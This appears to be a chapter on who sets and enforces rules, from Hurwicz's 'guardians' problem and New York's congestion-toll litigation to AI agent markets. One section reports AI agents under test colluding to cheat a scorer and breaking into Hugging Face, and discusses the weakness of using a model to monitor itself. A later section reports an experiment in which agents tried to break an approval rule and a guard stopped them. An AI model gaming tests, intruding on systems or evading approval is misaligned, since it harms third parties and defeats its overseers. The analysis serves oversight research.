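All the schemes described so far need people to collect the toll, pay the bonus or count the votes, and those people have interests of their own. Leonid Hurwicz, who shared a Nobel prize for his work on mechanism design, addressed this problem in his prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (Hurwicz, 2007). The question comes from the Roman poet Juvenal, who thought it useless to guard wives because husbands could not trust the guards either.

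### The guardians problem

Hurwicz rejects the common claim that a Nash equilibrium enforces itself. An agent at equilibrium cannot gain by switching to another legal action, but it may still gain by breaking the rules. He therefore distinguishes the game a legislator has in mind from the "true" game, which includes illegal actions and their actual consequences. Enforcement succeeds if illegal actions are less attractive than legal ones in the true game.

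Suppose drivers on road B owe a toll worth 30 minutes, and a driver can avoid it by hiding her number plate. If inspectors catch a quarter of the drivers who do this, a fine worth slightly more than 120 minutes would deter them. But a driver who is caught could offer the inspector a bribe worth 60 minutes to let her go. Both would gain, and hiding the plate would then cost her 15 minutes on average, half as much as the toll. If a supervisor discovers one bribe in ten, a penalty worth just over 600 minutes would deter the inspector from accepting. But an inspector facing that penalty would pay the supervisor up to 600 to keep quiet, so each level of oversight may have to resist a larger bribe than the level below it.

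Hurwicz thinks the chain of guards watching guards can end. Some rules need no guard because a device enforces them, such as one that slashes the tyres of anyone who uses a car park exit without permission. Ambition can also motivate officials to enforce rules. In one of his examples, members of an agency took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, until senior judicial officials set up a sting that advanced their own careers. Voters can remove officials who fail to supervise their staff. Guards can also watch each other in a circle, with the first guard watching the last. Hurwicz also describes "intervenors", honest people with enough power or respect to make others behave.

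Most of these answers depend on some of the honesty they are meant to produce. The circle works only if watching a guard makes that guard honest, but guards in a circle could share the bribes instead. Voters have to find out about corruption, but each gains little from investigating it, so oversight by voters is itself a social dilemma. Hurwicz concedes that self-interest won't always lead to honest enforcement, and gives Prohibition as an example of a law that nobody ever enforced effectively. An intervenor avoids the problem by not wanting the bribe, much as a prosocial agent doesn't want to slack. Good rules reduce the need for honest officials, but it is hard to see how rules could replace those officials entirely.

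### A public authority: New York's toll

The New York state legislature set the goals of New York City's congestion toll in 2019, according to the judge who later heard the main case about it (Liman, 2026, *Opinion and Order*). The legislature wanted the toll to reduce congestion and raise enough revenue to fund $15 billion of public transport projects, and it told an affiliate of the MTA to run the toll. The two goals can conflict, because a toll high enough to keep most cars out raises little money.

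The state also needed federal permission, since highways built with federal aid must be toll-free unless Congress has made an exception, as it did for congestion pricing in 1991. New York applied in June 2019 and signed an agreement in November 2024. The agreement limits how the state can spend the revenue and requires yearly audits, 60 days' notice of any change to the tolls, and monitoring for at least ten years. It also lists measures of success, including a 13.4% cut in vehicles entering the zone in the first phase. The MTA counted an 11% cut in the first year.

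In practice, one elected official could also stop the toll. Governor Kathy Hochul paused it in June 2024, just before it was due to start, and announced a lower rate after the November election (Land Line, *Court shuts down Trump's bid to end NYC congestion pricing*, 2026). The peak charge for cars will rise from $9 to $12 in 2028 (Land Line, *Did DOT flip on congestion pricing?*).

On 19 February 2025, the new Transportation Secretary, Sean Duffy, withdrew federal approval. He argued that the exception did not cover a charge for entering a whole zone, and that New York had designed the toll mainly to raise money. The MTA sued the same day. In April, Duffy threatened to hold up federal funds and approvals for other projects if the toll continued.

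Judge Lewis Liman blocked those threats in May. *Judge Blocks Trump From Forcing New York To End Congestion Pricing* (Colon, 2025) reports that at the hearing he asked why any state or city would invest in infrastructure if each new administration could reverse the last one's permission. The MTA told the court that doubts about the toll's future had already lowered the value of its bonds. Liman's concern also applies to the promised payments in the steering schemes.

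In his ruling of 3 March 2026, Liman found that federal law allows a toll on a whole zone, and that the Secretary may end the agreement only on the terms written in it. He cancelled Duffy's letters but refused to issue a permanent injunction. He declined to rule that the government needs New York's consent to end the agreement, because he had not considered whether a breach by New York would justify ending it. Liman noted that he could not give orders to the President and had no evidence that Duffy would disobey the court, so enforcement still depends on officials accepting a ruling they dislike.

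The federal government appealed on 1 May, according to Land Line's *DOT takes new route in congestion pricing battle with New York*. It now argues that the case belongs in a court for contract claims, and that an agency can always reconsider its approvals. In Streetsblog New York City's *Feds Characterize Trump As Mercurial King* (2026), which openly favours the toll, the law professor Roderick Hills says he knows of no case that gives agencies such a general power. He adds that the government did not make this argument in the lower court, so the appeal judges could ignore it. At the end of November the appeal was still pending and the toll was still in force, according to Streetsblog New York City's *MTA Lawyer To Judge* (2026).

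Many people have challenged or defended the toll in court, though opponents have had little success. A passengers' group and an environmental group joined the case on the MTA's side. Two suburban counties claimed that the toll was discriminatory and restricted the right to travel, but an appeals court rejected this in July 2026 (Law360, *2nd Circ. Rejects Bid To End NYC's Congestion Pricing*). In November a judge in New Jersey dismissed a claim for refunds because the federal law doesn't let private individuals sue under it (Chiem, 2026, *Suit Seeking NYC Congestion Pricing Toll Refunds Dismissed*). Drivers from New Jersey also can't vote for New York's legislators, so they lack the protection that voters provide in Hurwicz's answer.

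Earthjustice, which represented the two groups in court, says in *We Beat Trump on Congestion Pricing* that the MTA keeps the revenue and is spending it on projects such as station lifts, electric buses and a longer subway line. Lorry drivers benefit less. Unlike car drivers, they pay every time they enter the zone, and their association says that customers and limits on working hours often leave them no choice about when to drive.

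### An AI developer: the Hugging Face incident

A company that trains AI agents faces far fewer outside checks. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. About 1,200 agents had worked together to cheat on cybersecurity tests, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). Three outside researchers investigated for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and judged that the agents seemed to be driven mainly by understanding how the test's scorer worked (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

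The Hugging Face incident resembles reward hacking by a whole group, although a test score is not the same as a reward used in training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants independent investigators to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. Until someone does, we can't tell from the incident which rewards, if any, were at fault.

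OpenAI chose the agents' training and tests and controlled access to the evidence. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, the company set the terms of METR's investigation, limited it to one week of a two-month episode, and let the researchers into its offices for only a few days. Wijk and colleagues say that, apart from the redactions they note, OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions. OpenAI's own report covered the full two months, but in less depth.

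The investigators also had to rely on one of the models they were investigating, GPT-5.6 Sol, to search material that was too extensive to read by hand. A monitor that shares the weaknesses of the agents it watches adds less protection than an independent one. The investigators did not catch the model lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed. Wijk told The Indian Express that the AI analysis was "very credulous" about the rogue agents' reasoning.

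OpenAI slowed some research and strengthened its security after the incident, and it has reasons to prevent another, including its reputation. But it keeps the profits from more capable agents, while companies such as Hugging Face bear part of the risk. The risk to these other companies is an externality, and a firm that weighs only its own losses will spend too little on avoiding it. A company that suffers a break-in can sue over the damage, but outsiders have no general right to challenge a developer's choice of rewards before training begins.

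### The operator of a market

Agents with different owners may also trade through a marketplace or a shared protocol. The operator decides who may join, which trades are possible and how the system ranks offers or settles disputes. Many operators earn a commission, which gives them some reason, though perhaps not enough, to keep the market working well.

Suppose that the two firms in the earlier Cournot market sell through a platform that takes 5% of sales and, for simplicity, that this commission doesn't affect the firms' choices. When the firms compete, they sell about $4,644 of goods a round and the platform earns $232. When they collude by dividing the market between them, sales fall to $4,200 and the platform earns $210, so the platform would prefer to stop them. But the firms together gain about $356 before commission from colluding, so they could pay the platform far more than the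 $22 it loses to allow it. Buyers lose about $444, but each buyer may lose too little to justify investigating.

| | Public authority (New York's toll) | AI developer | Market operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the goal | State legislature, within federal law | The company | The operator or its founders |
| Who can change the rules | Legislature and MTA; the governor in practice | The company | Usually the operator |
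| Who can appeal | Anyone with a right to sue | Mostly victims, after harm occurs | Users, by complaining, leaving or sometimes suing |
| Who keeps the gains | The MTA, for public transport; drivers who save time | The company and its customers | The operator through fees; successful traders |

Users can leave a bad marketplace more easily than they can stop using a city's roads. But leaving doesn't help them much if most of the other buyers and sellers stay, because they would have few people to trade with in a new marketplace.

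### Proposals for agent markets

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that society should design agent markets deliberately instead of letting them grow by accident. They classify these markets by origin and by permeability, meaning how easily trouble can pass between them and the human economy. In a permeable market, a chain reaction among trading agents could destroy people's savings. They cite the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading is thought to have caused a sudden collapse in share prices.

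One suggestion is a separate currency for agents. If two assistants try to book the same hotel room for their users, one could give way in return for payment in this currency, then spend it on something its user wants more. Limits on exchanging the currency for ordinary money could slow the spread of a crisis. But the currency is useless if nobody can exchange it at all, so whoever sets the limits becomes an important rule-setter.

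Tomašev and colleagues point out that no single actor controls permeability. A platform that restricts outside trade may lose customers to one that doesn't, so every platform may stay open even if all would be safer closed. They also warn that more capable assistants negotiate better deals, which could widen inequality between their users. They argue for designed markets on conceptual grounds, without an experiment of their own.

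*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes dividing power among agents, software and people. Agents vote on the rules for particular tasks and write them as smart contracts, which are programs on a public blockchain. Other software carries out the work within those contracts. Humans judge disputes, and every agent has a human owner who receives its rewards and bears its penalties. Agents can decide what work to do, but only humans can change the founding rules and the standards for evaluating agents.

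The main advantage is that anyone can read the rules, even if nobody can follow the reasoning of the agents that wrote them. But readable rules can still be bad, as the fishing agents' low catch limits were. The system's founders also supply "clerk" agents that check people's identities, run debates and turn decisions into code. The clerks cannot vote, and humans can review their actions, but the other agents have to trust clerks they did not choose, because Ruan and Zhang leave elections for these posts to later work.

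Ruan and Zhang's central claim is that if each agent serves its own owner and most owners are reasonable, the group will serve society. The two-road example gives a reason to doubt this, since ten vehicles that each serve their owner perfectly all take road B and waste 150 vehicle-minutes. Holding the owners to account would not help unless the rules also charged them for the delay they cause others. The agents might pass such a rule, but the structure doesn't guarantee it. Ruan and Zhang describe a pre-registered test of their claim, in which 50 to 1,000 agents share a pool of resources and produce things together.

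*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) offers the most direct experimental evidence on rules of the three proposals, though in a narrower setting. In its experiment, an agent holds a confidential file and needs a specialist. Sending the file to an outside specialist requires approval. The agent earns 10 points if it sends the file without asking and 9 if it asks first. Using a specialist in the same organisation earns between 2 and 10 points. Four models played 384 episodes under each of six arrangements.

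| Arrangement | Broke the rule | Finished the task properly |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 12.0% | 86.5% |
| Short written rule | 7.0% | 90.9% |
| Detailed written rule | 0% | 95.1% |
| Detailed rule plus original permission | 1.8% | 93.5% |
| Guard using a changeable record | 5.7% | 93.2% |
| Guard using the original permission | 0% | 95.6% |

There were no violations under either the detailed written rule or the stronger guard. Agents never tried to break the written rule. Under the stronger guard, they attempted violations in 51 episodes, and the guard stopped them every time. In 44 of those episodes, the agent then found a permitted way to finish. A written rule works only if the model follows it, and a different model may not. A guard relies on its record of permissions, so whoever controls that record also needs watching. DeepSeek V3.2 accounted for 18 of the weaker guard's 22 failures.

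Zero violations in 384 independent episodes would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.8%. More importantly, only one agent in each episode made decisions, and the other roles were only places it could send the work. The experiment therefore didn't test bargaining or collusion, which are among the main risks in a market. The simulated Cournot market came closer to testing an operator's power, but a program issued the fines, so the simulation didn't test whether agents could bribe an enforcer.

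### What current law covers

No general law in force in the EU or the United States appears to regulate the rewards given to groups of AI agents or the rules of the markets where they interact. Most AI laws instead apply to models, particular uses of AI, and the companies involved.

The EU's AI Act comes close to covering rewards. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to document what a model is designed to optimise for, with some exceptions for open-source models. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents. A regulator can ask to see the documents, but it doesn't approve the rewards in advance. The risk assessment could cover how multiple copies of a model behave together, but the duty falls on the model's developer, not on whoever runs a market where several developers' models trade.

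US congressman Suhas Subramanyam told The Indian Express that reporting incidents like OpenAI's is still voluntary. He supports proposed laws that would create independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents, but the law defines these narrowly and doesn't regulate rewards.

Older laws sometimes cover more because they apply to an activity whether people or programs carry it out. EU rules require stock exchanges to be able to halt trading after a large price movement, and to make their members test trading algorithms. American exchanges also halt trading automatically. These rules govern groups of automated agents, but they apply to financial instruments, so they would not usually cover a market where agents trade hotel rooms or computing time. Competition law bans firms from agreeing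 to fix prices, even if they use software to do it. It is less clear how the law applies when programs divide a market without being told to, since there may be no agreement to prove.

Other laws have begun to regulate the incentives that algorithms set for groups of workers. China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms require platforms to protect workers' rights when distributing orders and setting pay, rewards and penalties. EU countries have until December 2026 to adopt a directive that gives platform workers more information about automated decisions and a right to have a person review important ones. There is still hardly any regulation of the incentives that people set for groups of algorithms.

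### One rule-setter or several

One argument for a single rule-setter is speed. Tomašev and colleagues point out that agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, too fast for people to supervise each one. New York took more than five years to get from its toll application to a federal agreement. A single authority is also easier to hold responsible. A New Yorker who dislikes the toll can blame the legislature, the governor, the MTA or the federal government, and each can blame the others.

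Several rule-setters may also undo each other's work. Suppose the city and the state both notice the congestion on road B, and each adds a toll equivalent to 30 minutes, which would be correct on its own. The combined toll is now equivalent to 60 minutes, before counting the drive itself, so everyone takes A. The average journey goes back to 60 minutes, and the whole gain is lost.

The case for having several rule-setters is that each can correct the others' mistakes and limit their power. In New York, a court stopped a federal official from ending the toll by letter, and the federal agreement limits how the MTA can spend the revenue. Liman also notes that Congress wanted states to experiment with ways to reduce traffic, and trying different rules in different places produces evidence that a single national rule cannot.

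Requiring more approvals keeps out more bad rules but also blocks more good ones. Suppose a reviewer wrongly accepts 20% of bad rules and wrongly rejects 20% of good ones. If three such reviewers must all approve a rule, and their mistakes are independent, only 0.8% of bad rules will pass, but about 49% of good ones will be rejected. Reviewers who rely on the same data or the same AI model will tend to make the same mistakes, so the extra reviews will catch fewer bad rules.

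Requiring many approvals also favours whatever is already in place. This delayed New York's toll until January 2025 and has since helped to preserve it. Hills expects the appeal judges to be reluctant to disturb an arrangement that has worked for almost two years. An early mistake in an agent market could become just as hard to remove.

A compromise is to let a single body stop a dangerous system quickly but require several to agree before its goals change. In AgentCity's version, software freezes suspicious work without waiting for a human, and people decide what happens afterwards. But if nobody limits how long a stop can last, whoever can stop the system also has power over its goals. Hochul's pause had no end date, and for about six months it overrode a goal the legislature had written into law.
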